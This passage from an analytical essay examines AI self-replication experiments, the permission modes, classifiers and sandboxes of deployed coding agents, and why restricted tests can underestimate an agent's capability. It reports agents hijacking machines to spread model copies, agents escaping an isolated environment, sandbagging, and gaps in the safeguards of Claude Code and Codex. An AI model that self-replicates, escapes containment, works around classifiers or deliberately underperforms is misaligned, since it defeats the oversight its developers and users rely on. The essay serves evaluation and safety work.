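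The Claude and GPT agents also did not copy themselves. They could not access their own weights, which are on their developers' servers, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install. The 81% figure therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another company's model on a weak machine. The experiment provides no evidence about whether Opus 4.6 could steal its own weights. In some runs, an agent downloaded Qwen from a public website instead of using the files provided, though nobody had suggested it. Obtaining weights may be trivial for an agent that is willing to spread a public model.

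For the Claude models, gaining control of the target was easier than copying and installing the model. Opus 4.6 gained full control in 35 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse. Opus 4.5 did so in all 37, but produced only six working copies. The rise in the replication rate from 16% for Opus 4.5 to 81% for Opus 4.6 came entirely from better copying and installation. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 of 47 runs and produced a working copy in nine. Air and colleagues report that runs that failed after the model gained control typically ran out of context or time, which suggests that a different scaffold or a longer limit would have raised the score.

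The copies could continue the process. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had rented and prepared all four machines and set them up so that the same name led from each machine to the next. In repeated container tests, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, though the flaws differed between targets.

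### How far could it spread?

Palisade also published a simulator that applies the measured success rates and times to an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that a simulated Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The researchers stress that this is an upper limit, not a realistic baseline, because real defences would stop most attempts and the agent would have to find its own targets.

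Simple compounding gives nearly the same number. If each copy has an 81% chance of making another in each 45-minute round, the total grows by a factor of 1.81 per round and reaches about 13,000 after 16 rounds. But Opus installed copies of Qwen, which is much worse at the task. If Opus keeps attacking from the first machine while its Qwen copies succeed 19% of the time, the same 16 rounds produce about 65 copies, even with unlimited weak targets.

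Outside experts raised other objections in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said the experiment was a series of fairly standard intrusion steps. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the agent "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer). These remarks count against the idea of machine life, but an agent can still produce a working copy of itself through familiar steps.

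The objection about size is stronger. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would look suspicious, and Watkins thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos needs too many resources to replicate at present. The objection applies less to Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one GPU and matched GPT-5.4's success rate. Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine in places where people run AI systems, which are also the places with suitable GPUs.

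Newer work examines other sources of compute. Clark describes in *Import AI 467* a prototype virus from the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs its model on the GPUs of computers it has infected, so it has to obtain its own compute. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports on Anthropic's experiments with cheap connected devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, though in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps.

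Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) argue that the experiments do not show self-replication, because the controlling model ran elsewhere. If so, that model never had to secure the compute it depended on. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post. The models that could complete the task were larger than the small ones Zhou and Freeman have in mind for such devices. They expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

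### Too generous at one stage, too strict at another

The four main studies differ most in how they treat compute and installation.

| Stage | Kinniment and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Theft left out; public models used | Handed over | Handed over for open models; not copied for proprietary ones | Handed over; Claude and GPT copied Qwen's |
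| Compute | Cloud account handed over; agent had to set up the server | Handed over | Handed over | Agent had to take over a weak, named machine |
| Working installation | Required in separate tasks; none completed | Required; 11 of 32 systems succeeded | Cluster did most of the work | Required; up to 81% succeeded |
| Money or other means | Accounts and a debit card handed over | Absent | Absent | Absent |
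| Surviving shutdown | One task on restarting after a crash; none completed | Separate scenario, with some successes | Tested against an automated process | Absent |

None of the four tests required an agent to earn money to pay for its own computing. An agent on a hijacked machine doesn't pay for computing, so it may be able to go without earning money until the owner notices.

Survival is harder to skip. *Self-Sovereign Agent (2026)* expresses the condition as a race, in which copies must appear faster than defenders remove them:

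$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Palisade came close to measuring the rate of replication under favourable conditions, where each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that organisations take to detect an intrusion. That figure covers intrusions in general, and an owner might notice much sooner that somebody else was using an expensive GPU server. Defenders would have more time with the devices in Anthropic's study, since Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. Only Zhang and colleagues removed copies during the test, and they used a simple automated process with no human defenders.

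A single test can also overestimate an agent's capabilities in some ways and underestimate them in others. Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents accounts and overrode their refusals, which could inflate the results, but used simple scaffolds and no task-specific training, which could lower them. Palisade's targets were too easy for estimating what an agent could do against a defended network, but its test is too strict for an agent that starts with a login to a GPU server, because that agent doesn't need to break in.

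Palisade's counts allow a rough estimate of the difference. Qwen3.6-27B gained control of the target in 28 of 48 runs and produced a working copy in 16 of those, so it succeeded in 33% of all runs and 57% of the runs in which it controlled the machine. If the other 20 runs would have gone equally well once it had control, 57% is the better estimate for an agent that already has the login. For an agent that has to find and break into a well-defended server, even 33% is probably far too high.

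## What do deployed coding and computer-use agents start with?

A deployed agent's starting affordances depend on the product's settings and on what is on the computer or in the accounts where it runs. The settings change quickly. During 2026, for example, the default in Claude Code moved from human approval of most actions to automatic approval. The details below describe autumn 2026 and may soon be out of date.

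### Claude Code on a developer's computer

Claude Code runs in a terminal or a code editor and starts in one folder, the working directory, which usually holds a software project. It can read and edit files, run shell commands and fetch web pages. The session's permission mode determines how much of this it does without asking. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. In the most permissive mode, bypassPermissions, almost every action runs immediately.

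Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that developers had to switch auto mode on themselves when it launched. By September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, it is the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Runs started by a developer's script still begin in Manual mode. In these runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has approved it in advance or provided another way to answer approval requests.

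Auto mode checks each action in a fixed order, beginning with any rules the user has written. Most reads, and most edits inside the working directory, go ahead without review. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. By default, the classifier lets the agent make read-only web requests, install software the project already lists, and push code to the repository it is working in. It also lets the agent read the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep access keys, and send each key to the service it belongs to. An agent in an ordinary session may therefore start with working credentials and permission to use them.

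The actions that the classifier blocks by default overlap with the stages of replication. They include:

- launching an autonomous agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox
- requesting credentials from the cloud service that hosts the machine
- connecting to neighbouring containers that the agent did not start
- opening a tunnel that exposes the machine to the public internet
- granting new permissions in a cloud account

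An agent trying to start a copy of itself elsewhere would probably need to take at least one of these blocked actions. But another model decides what to block, and Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". A user can also lift many of the blocks by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's actions. Claude Code generally withholds the results of those actions so that hostile text on a web page cannot manipulate the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier often evaluates a command without the text the agent has just read. It also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". However, it rereads the conversation at every check, so unlike a written rule, such a limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation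 and drops that message.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. If there is nobody to ask, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. It may look for another way to do the same thing, which could be a harmless workaround or a way past the restriction.

### Permission to act and the reach of an action

A permission mode determines whether a command runs, while the machine and any sandbox around it determine what the command can reach. Claude Code has an operating-system-enforced sandbox for shell commands, but it is off by default and unavailable on native Windows.

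When the sandbox is on, commands can write to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, and they need approval to contact a new network domain. These restrictions don't cover Claude's file and web tools or local MCP servers, which are programs that connect the agent to other software. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to retry it outside, and in auto mode the classifier decides. Sandboxed commands could read saved login keys by default, according to a June version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

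By default, a command that passes review runs with roughly the same file and network access as the developer. Claude's file tools are slightly more limited, because Claude Code asks the user for permission the first time Claude uses them to read something outside the working directory.

The bypassPermissions mode removes the classifier as well. Users must enable it when they start a session and accept a warning. Their own rules against particular actions still apply, and Claude Code still prompts for approval before running commands it recognises as deleting something critical, such as the home directory. Since version 2.1.311, another setting can turn off that prompt too.

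Anthropic tells users to reserve this mode for isolated environments, such as containers without internet access. Many evaluators test agents in a similar way, letting them act freely inside a small, closed environment. In the default deployment, many of the agent's actions are reviewed, but they can reach the developer's files, credentials and network. Each arrangement therefore limits the agent in a way the other doesn't. An agent has the widest affordances when a user ignores the advice and runs the permissive mode on an ordinary laptop.

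### Codex draws the boundary elsewhere

Codex relies more on the sandbox. OpenAI says the default mode for local work, workspace-write, lets the agent read files, edit those in the project folder and run routine commands there. Network access is off in this mode unless the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Codex* adds that the operating system enforces the sandbox.

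Suppose an agent tries to run a command that downloads a page of documentation. In a default Claude Code session, the classifier would normally allow it. In a default Codex session, the command has no network access, so the agent has to request wider access or do without the page. An evaluator who reports only that the scaffold was "Claude Code" or "Codex" therefore hasn't told readers whether the agent could use the internet.

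Codex has separate settings for what the agent can reach and when it must ask for approval. The usual low-risk combination is workspace-write with approval "on request", in which the agent works inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. By default, the user answers these requests, but the user can also hand eligible ones to a reviewer agent. Full access combines danger-full-access mode, which removes the file and network boundaries, with an instruction never to stop for approval.

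An agent's access and its approval requirements can be set separately. An agent confined to a project folder might never have to ask for approval, while one with access to the whole machine might have to ask often. "Runs without approval" can therefore describe both the confined agent and an agent with full access, although their affordances are very different.

Codex can request approval when an action in a connected app would have side effects. OpenAI always requires approval if the app labels the action as destructive, but this protection depends on the app labelling its actions correctly.

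### Agents in the cloud

Coding agents can also run in the cloud instead of on the developer's computer. Anthropic runs each cloud session of Claude Code in a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the project. The machine has about 4 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. It doesn't contain the files or passwords on the developer's laptop.

These limits would make it hard to host a copy of a capable model. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model in Palisade's replication experiments, has 27 billion weights and takes up 54 GB at the common size of two bytes per weight, nearly twice the disk's capacity. A compressed version might fit but would run slowly without a GPU. An agent in such a session would more plausibly use the machine to reach a better-equipped one.

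By default, the session can contact a list of approved domains, including software repositories, code-hosting sites and cloud providers. The list is broad enough to include every address ending in amazonaws.com, and anyone with an Amazon Web Services account can put files at such an address. Users can also choose full internet access or none. OpenAI similarly lets users of Codex in the cloud allow either the full internet or selected domains.

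Connectors, which link the agent to services such as Slack or Google Drive, bypass even a strict domain list because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. For example, a session can post to Slack through a connector even if Slack is not an approved domain.

The cloud version also keeps the user's real GitHub credential outside the virtual machine, and a separate program, called a proxy, adds it to the agent's requests. Users can store keys for other services in the same way. The agent can then use a credential without being able to read or copy it, and it loses that access when the session ends. On a laptop, an agent that reads a key from a file could save the key somewhere else. Keys that a user puts in the cloud environment's ordinary variables are not protected in this way, because any command can read them.

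### Scheduled runs and subagents

An agent can start without the user present. Anthropic's cloud scheduled tasks, still a research preview, run a saved prompt as often as once an hour. An event on GitHub or a request from another program can also start them. The agent normally runs in auto mode and works even while the user's laptop is closed.

A new scheduled task includes every service the user has connected, unless the user removes some. The agent can read from and write to these services, and its actions appear under the user's name. A task meant to sort bug reports might start with the ability to change documents in an unrelated app because its owner never reviewed the list. The saved prompt does not count as the user's consent to particular actions during the run. If an action needs a person's approval, the run waits until somebody answers.

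Tasks can also run locally, with direct access to the user's files and tools. But Anthropic notes that these tasks start only while the app is open and the computer is awake.

One session can also run many agents. A subagent is a separate Claude session that does part of a job and reports back. For larger jobs, Claude can write a dynamic workflow, a program that launches many subagents and combines their results. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, workflows are on by default for the Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, and the software prompts the user to confirm the first time one starts.

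By default, a Claude Code workflow runs up to 16 agents at once. Users can raise this limit to as many as 256, and each run can use up to 1,000 agents in total. Claude Code normally advises the model to use fewer than ten agents, but a prompt that calls for more overrides this advice. The user sees a warning if a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is projected to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues. If each agent used 60,000 tokens, 25 agents would use 1.5 million tokens and a full run of 1,000 would use 60 million.

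The user's subscription or budget is often the tighter limit on tokens, but even that may only delay the work. When a subscriber's interactive session reaches its usage limit, a workflow can wait for the limit to reset and then continue by itself, up to two times, if the reset is less than 24 hours away.

A workflow can try several approaches to the same problem and have some agents check the work of others. In effect, this lets it keep the best of several attempts, whereas METR's success rates are based on single attempts.

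In auto mode, the classifier also checks subagents. It reviews the task before a subagent starts, checks the subagent's actions by the same rules as in the main session, and reviews the work at the end. If the final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning attached.

Agents can communicate beyond a single job. Anthropic lets Claude message the user's other Claude Code sessions, including those on another machine or in the cloud. Several agents can also message one another directly in "agent teams", an experimental feature that is off by default.

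### Memory between sessions

A Claude Code session starts with an empty context, as a METR run does, but then loads two kinds of saved text. Anthropic describes these as instruction files that people write about a project and notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. According to Engineer's Codex, this note-taking is on by default, and the notes can include build commands, debugging methods and details of the software's design.

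These notes give a deployed agent some of the background that METR deliberately avoids requiring in its tasks. An agent that spent an hour on Monday working out how to run a project's tests can read the answer on Tuesday. The notes could also preserve an acquired affordance, such as the location of a password file that the agent came across during another task. Anthropic restricts changes to most of Claude Code's own configuration files but exempts these notes because the agent has to be able to update them.

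An agent can still act against the saved text. Anthropic says that Claude treats both kinds of saved text as context, and recommends a technical block for anything that must never happen. A line such as "never touch the production database" in an instruction file therefore makes that action less likely but doesn't remove the affordance.

### Personal agents

Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, act through accounts that the user connects. Their abilities depend more on what those accounts permit than on a particular computer. Email is an especially powerful affordance because an agent with access to an inbox can send messages in the user's name and may be able to read the login codes and password-reset links that other services send there.

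OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, for example, operates a remote browser, uses connected apps and can act on websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI advises users to take over the browser to enter a password instead of typing it in a message to the agent. It also recommends connecting only the apps a task needs, and warns against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." Finally, it advises clearing the browser's data after sensitive sessions, which suggests that some data can otherwise carry over to later ones.

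Sherwood News, citing OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix, reported that the company had trained the agent to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as online purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking. This training limits what the agent is inclined to do. If the browser is logged in to a shop with a saved payment card, the agent can buy something whether or not it asks first. A spending limit set by the bank would reduce the affordance itself.

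These details come from an older product and may not apply to Dots or Muse, but they show why a test of a coding agent is a poor guide to what a personal agent can do. A model that fails long programming tasks could still send an email or place an order, because both are short tasks once the accounts are connected.

### From settings to actual use

Default settings don't show how many people keep them, or how carefully users read approval requests. If a user accepts every request, the agent can do almost everything it could do with requests turned off, only more slowly.

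OpenAI has described how it sets up Codex for its own staff. Its required settings allow only the read-only and workspace-write modes, which rules out full access. OpenAI lets Codex connect to expected internet destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A reviewer agent handles eligible approval requests. This setup gives Codex more network access than the default and requires less human attention, but Codex still works inside a sandbox.

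This is the configuration of one company, which has its own security staff and unusual reasons for caution, so an independent developer might choose very different settings. The configuration also doesn't show how often the reviewer agent approves requests. A reviewer that approved 99% of requests would restrict an agent much less than one that approved half, even under the same setting.

OpenAI restricts its agents' network access but gives them large token budgets, as its researchers' daily spending shows. A test with open internet access and a small token budget would differ from OpenAI's own use in both respects. The internet access could raise the agent's score, while the small budget could lower it.

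Records of real runs can also be misleading. Claude Code marks a scheduled task as successful when it ends normally, even if the network blocked a request or the agent couldn't complete the work. Counting these labels would therefore overestimate how often agents finish their tasks, and Anthropic tells users to read the transcript to find out what happened. A session's age is also an unreliable measure of how long the agent worked. A cloud machine pauses after a few idle minutes and resumes when the user sends another message, so a three-day-old session may contain only an hour of work.

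In the table below, the coding agent is Claude Code on a developer's computer and the personal agent is ChatGPT agent. The replication column is based on the four main studies in the previous section, which differ from one another.

| | METR's autonomy test | A typical replication test | Coding agent by default | Coding agent at its most permissive | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | Those of the chosen scaffold, plus the task's files | Command line, often with the model's files supplied | Shell, file and web tools, connected services | The same | Remote browser and connected apps |
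| **Network** | Undisclosed for individual tasks | Varies, from a local link to internet access | The computer's own connection, with review of most commands | The computer's own connection, without review | Web access through the browser |
| **Run length and tokens** | Limits undisclosed | Varies; two hours for the largest models in one study | Depends on the user's plan or budget | The same | Unclear |
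| **Scaffold and subagents** | ReAct, Claude Code or Codex | Varies, from simple loops to structured planning | Claude Code; 16 agents at once in a workflow | Claude Code; up to 256 at once if the user raises the limit | OpenAI's own scaffold; subagents unclear |
| **Lasting memory** | None between runs | Unclear | Instruction files and the agent's own notes | The same | Browser data may remain; other memory unclear |
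| **Credentials and money** | None of a user's accounts; money only in a separate test | Sometimes accounts, a debit card or planted login details | Keys on the computer and connected accounts | The same | Connected accounts and logged-in websites |
| **Human approval** | None during a run | Usually none; overseers helped in the 2023 study | The user answers some requests; the classifier replaces most | Almost none | The agent's training tells it to ask before purchases |
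| **Safety classifiers** | Varies; OpenAI also supplied a version of one model apparently without its usual safeguards | Unclear | A classifier reviews many actions | No review of actions | Several layers of safeguards |

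## When does a restricted test underestimate an agent?

An agent's failure in a restricted test supports the claim that it cannot do the task in deployment only if the evaluator can rule out the difference in affordances as the cause.

The most direct way to avoid underestimating an agent is to test it with at least the affordances it will have in deployment. Evaluators have to compare each affordance separately, because extra freedom in one respect, such as acting without approval, does not make up for a missing network connection.

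Matching a deployment this closely can be expensive or dangerous. An evaluator may instead show that the missing affordances make no difference, for example by repeating a sample of the runs with a network connection and getting the same results.

The agent may also have failed at a step that doesn't need the missing affordances. In METR's 2023 restart task, for example, the agent's command could have shut down its own scaffold, and more money or a faster connection would not have helped. But the missing affordances could still matter if they let the agent get around the step. An agent that fails to write an installation script offline might download a finished one once it is online.

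### Four conditions

A missing affordance makes a test underestimate an agent when four things are true together:

1. Some workable route to the goal needs the affordance.
2. The evaluator withheld or limited it.
3. The model can use it.
4. The deployment supplies it or lets the agent obtain it.

If any of the four conditions is false, the evaluator can ignore that affordance. If all four are true, the size of the error depends on what else the agent could do. An agent with no other way to complete the task scores zero, while one with a harder alternative scores above zero but still too low.

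A small token budget can make a test underestimate an agent, just as a missing tool can. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured capability.

The third condition explains why the same affordance helps some models and not others. In Palisade's replication experiment, a login to the target would have changed little for Claude Opus 4.5, which broke in every time, but would probably have helped Qwen3.6-27B a lot. When a company updates its model, a network connection that was useless to the old version may also become valuable to the new one, even if nobody changes the settings.

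A failed run is weak evidence about this condition if the agent gave up early. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark of agents with large sets of tools, found that GPT-5 tended to do this after temporary tool errors.

The product's settings aren't enough to check the fourth condition, because agents can acquire affordances. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents first escaped their isolated environment, and that hundreds of agents eventually took part. A list of their starting affordances would have left out both the way they escaped and the message board they used.

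Affordances can also matter only in combination. Renting a server usually takes both an internet connection and a means of payment. An evaluator who restores only one of these sees no improvement and might conclude that it is irrelevant, although an agent with both could rent the server. Testing missing affordances one at a time is therefore not enough when an approach requires several of them.

### A worked example

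The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has to get a program running on a server it can reach over a local link. It must find the login details, prepare the server, download a missing component, and start the program. Only the download needs internet access. The agent's chances of passing each stage, if it has passed the earlier ones, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Test | Calculation | Chance of success |
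|---|---|---|
| No internet access | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0 × 0.9 | 0 |
| Internet access | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.324 |
| No internet access, but the tester supplies the component | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 | 0.648 |

An agent that would succeed about a third of the time online scores zero on the offline test. In 72% of runs, it reaches the download stage and stops there, because that is the one stage the test makes impossible. The score doesn't show this, but a record of where each run stopped would.

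Supplying the component gives an upper bound of 0.648, because the agent's real chance of completing the download cannot be higher than 1. This bound can be useful when an evaluator doesn't want to put a dangerous agent online. If the agent succeeded only 2% of the time when given the component, letting it download the component itself could not raise its success rate above 2%.

That bound assumes that the internet helps only with the download. If documentation found online raised the agent's chances at the second and fourth stages to 0.95, the upper bound would be 0.81. The original bound also assumes that the agent does as well with the tester's component as with one it downloaded itself. An agent that downloads a component may also read its instructions, which could make the last stage easier.

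Multiplying the stages' success rates also accounts for only one route to the goal. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested how well such products predict success on ten tasks. They measured the success rate at each stage from 100 samples and compared the product with the results of 100 complete runs. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent completed every stage in order, the estimate was good for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any correct final answer, the estimate was consistently too low, and significantly so for seven tasks. The agents, mostly based on GPT-4o, had found other ways to the answer, even though the researchers had chosen tasks whose steps depended on one another. In the invented example, even the offline score of zero would be wrong if the agent found an old copy of the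 component on the server.

### Several attempts

A deployed agent may be able to try again. If five attempts are independent and each has a 0.324 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.324)^5 \approx 0.86.$$

The chance that all five attempts succeed is about 0.4%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes the chance of at least one success as an optimistic bound on a model's capabilities and the chance that every attempt succeeds as a pessimistic one. For a dangerous task, the optimistic figure is usually the relevant one if the agent can fail without consequences. If the first failure alerts a security team that shuts the agent down, the single-attempt success rate is a better guide.

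Attempts are often not independent. Suppose a firewall blocks the download in half of all deployments, while in the other half the download always works. The average chance of passing that stage is still 0.5, and a single attempt still succeeds 32.4% of the time. But an agent behind the firewall fails every time, so five attempts succeed at least once in only about 50% of deployments. If one cause determined the outcome of every attempt, trying five times would be no better than trying once.

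Agents can also do better than independence implies. If a failed stage doesn't undo the earlier ones, and the agent can try each stage up to five times, its chance of finishing is about 97%. Memory and storage that last between runs are therefore important affordances, and METR's test does not provide them.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out how much difference this makes to a safety claim. It uses results from an earlier evaluation by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who divided a task into four milestones and started the agent ten times from a prepared state before each one. The agent failed all 40 times. From these results, the paper calculates how many attempts at individual milestones a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%.

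The record covers at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Ten failures at each milestone are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% per milestone. At that rate, an agent that must restart after each failure has about a 0.006% chance of getting the four successes in a row it needs from any given starting point, and 169 attempts contain 166 possible starting points. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, in a row or not, which accumulate much faster.

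Even these limits depend on untested assumptions. The agent must have no other route and no way to skip a milestone. Its chance of passing each milestone must also never exceed the chance measured from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that this last assumption can fail if the agent improves between attempts or if several attempts share a cause. An agent that takes notes on its mistakes might well improve, so a clean record from isolated runs is rather weak evidence about a long deployment with memory.

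### When extra affordances lower the score

The reasoning so far suggests that evaluators could avoid underestimation by giving an agent everything it might have in deployment. Extra affordances cannot reduce the best result an agent could achieve, provided it is free to ignore them. If the affordances in set *A* are all included in set *B*, and *V\** is the success rate under the best possible strategy, then

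$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; V^*(A) \le V^*(B).$$

Tests measure what an agent does, and real agents do not follow the best possible strategy, so their scores can fall when they get more tools.

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 general-knowledge questions each. Without any tool, the models answered 98.2% correctly. When they had a tool that was related to the question's subject but no help in answering it, they answered 63.5% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, could identify an anemometer without a tool, but when given a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Its score fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials.

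Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected, and adding one sentence to the instructions raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, so the lower scores were not due to missing knowledge. The tests used short questions and models that are now old, so the results are poor evidence of how much current agents would lose, but they do show that an evaluator cannot assume the loss is zero.

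Using tools can also make an agent perform worse. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that access to tools lowered Gemini 3's score by about 11% on problems that were easy for it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes how a wrong web search result can displace a fact the model knew, and how an empty result can lead the model to give up on an answer it would otherwise have got right.

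An agent also can't fully ignore a tool whose description is in its context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup in which 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens before any work begins. When Anthropic let its models search for the same tools as needed, instead of loading every description at the start, Claude Opus 4's accuracy in internal tests rose from 49% to 74%. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 gained less, from 79.5% to 88.1%. *ComplexMCP* also found that newer models are less affected by large toolsets. With more than 300 tools to choose from, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely kept their performance.

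Testing an agent with at least the affordances it will have in deployment is good protection against underestimating it, but not a guarantee. An agent that fails with 300 tools might succeed with the five it gets in deployment. If an evaluator tests the agent both ways, the higher score is the better estimate of its ability, after allowing for chance.

### Can a failed test set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that safety can't be inferred from failed tests, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance. This objection applies even when the test has every affordance of the deployment. A model can also learn from text in its context, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills while working on it. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing would not remove the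 problem, because it is inherent in judging capability from behaviour.

They consider the problem worse for agents acting on their own than for human misuse. To assess misuse, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. That standard doesn't apply to a misaligned autonomous agent, which might use abilities that no evaluator discovered. It might also fail the test on purpose. Training a model on the task can expose deliberate failure if humans have examples to train it on, but they have none for methods that nobody has thought of yet.

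This argument means that evaluators can't prove a model could never do something. Companies usually need a narrower claim, such as that a particular agent with a stated set of affordances is very unlikely to complete a particular task over the next few months. Evaluators can support such a claim with either a wide margin or a clear failure at something the task requires.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) takes the first approach. It proposes setting capability thresholds conservatively, so that an agent below them would probably be safe even if evaluators had missed some of its ability. The margin needed depends on the missing affordances. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous task would take a human expert 40 hours and that an agent's time horizon in a restricted test is one hour. If the curve is as steep as in the first worked example on time horizons, the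 agent would complete the task about 4% of the time. If the deployment's extra affordances quadrupled its horizon, its success rate would rise to 12%, and it would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

The fortyfold gap between the agent and the task is therefore too small to be reassuring. With a horizon of one minute, the same calculation gives a 0.4% chance of success per attempt after the fourfold gain, and about 2% over five attempts. Both results depend on extending the curve well beyond the tasks used to fit it, which is another reason to want a wide margin.

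The second approach appears in *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out what a developer must show to argue that a system is incapable of causing unacceptable harm. A team of testers first identifies strategies the system could use to cause such harm if nothing restricted it. They then design simpler tasks that any system capable of those strategies should be able to do. If the system fails these tasks even after training on them, the developer can argue that it could not carry out the strategies either. The developer also has to show that the training brings out the system's abilities, that the system won't learn the tasks during deployment, and that the testers are good enough at finding strategies.

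That last requirement is the hardest to check. A simpler task is a prerequisite only if every workable strategy depends on it. Højmark and colleagues found that agents got around supposedly necessary steps even in much easier settings. The argument is most convincing when the missing ability is general. For example, an agent that cannot recover from ordinary errors will struggle with almost any long task, whatever tools it has.

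Some failures are also more informative than others. METR (2024) advises evaluators, in its elicitation guidelines, to make a basic effort first, then examine the remaining failures and treat them differently depending on whether further work would easily fix them. For example, a run that ended because the agent misread the format of a tool's output is weak evidence about the agent's limits, much weaker than repeated failure to form a workable plan despite better prompts and plenty of time.

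*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a system is not capable of serious harm from the claim that it is capable but restricted. A failure caused by a closed network supports only the second claim, which stops being true once someone opens the network. Many offline results are of this kind, but they look like evidence of inability when a report states only that the agent "failed".

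After assessing agents from four AI companies, METR judged that those of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR's warning that "this risk could increase rapidly". METR's conclusion is limited to agents from those months, large deployments and active investigations, so later evidence can supersede it without showing that it was wrong at the time.

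Developers can strengthen such claims by telling evaluators about conditions that a test cannot reveal. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also expected extending this approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

Safety margins are becoming harder to demonstrate, because the agents for which they matter most are now often the hardest to measure. A careful argument for a margin starts from the upper end of the plausible range for an agent's ability. That range was already wide in 2025, when METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 75 to 350 minutes. METR (2026) could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon robustly, so there is no reliable upper end to start from.

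Barnett and Thiergart are right that a safety argument should not rest only on tests the agent failed, but their recommendations still allow limited claims based on such tests. They want much more conservative thresholds than reliable tests would require, and they want outside auditors to have the same scaffolds and training access as the developer. Both measures would make an agent's failure more informative.

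### Controlling the affordances instead

A company can still decide what an agent is allowed to reach when evaluators can't say with confidence what it is able to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Apollo Research published in November 2025, takes this approach because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, what skills make up those capabilities, or how strong they would have to be. It proposes managing three things outside the model: the model's deployment context, affordances and permissions.

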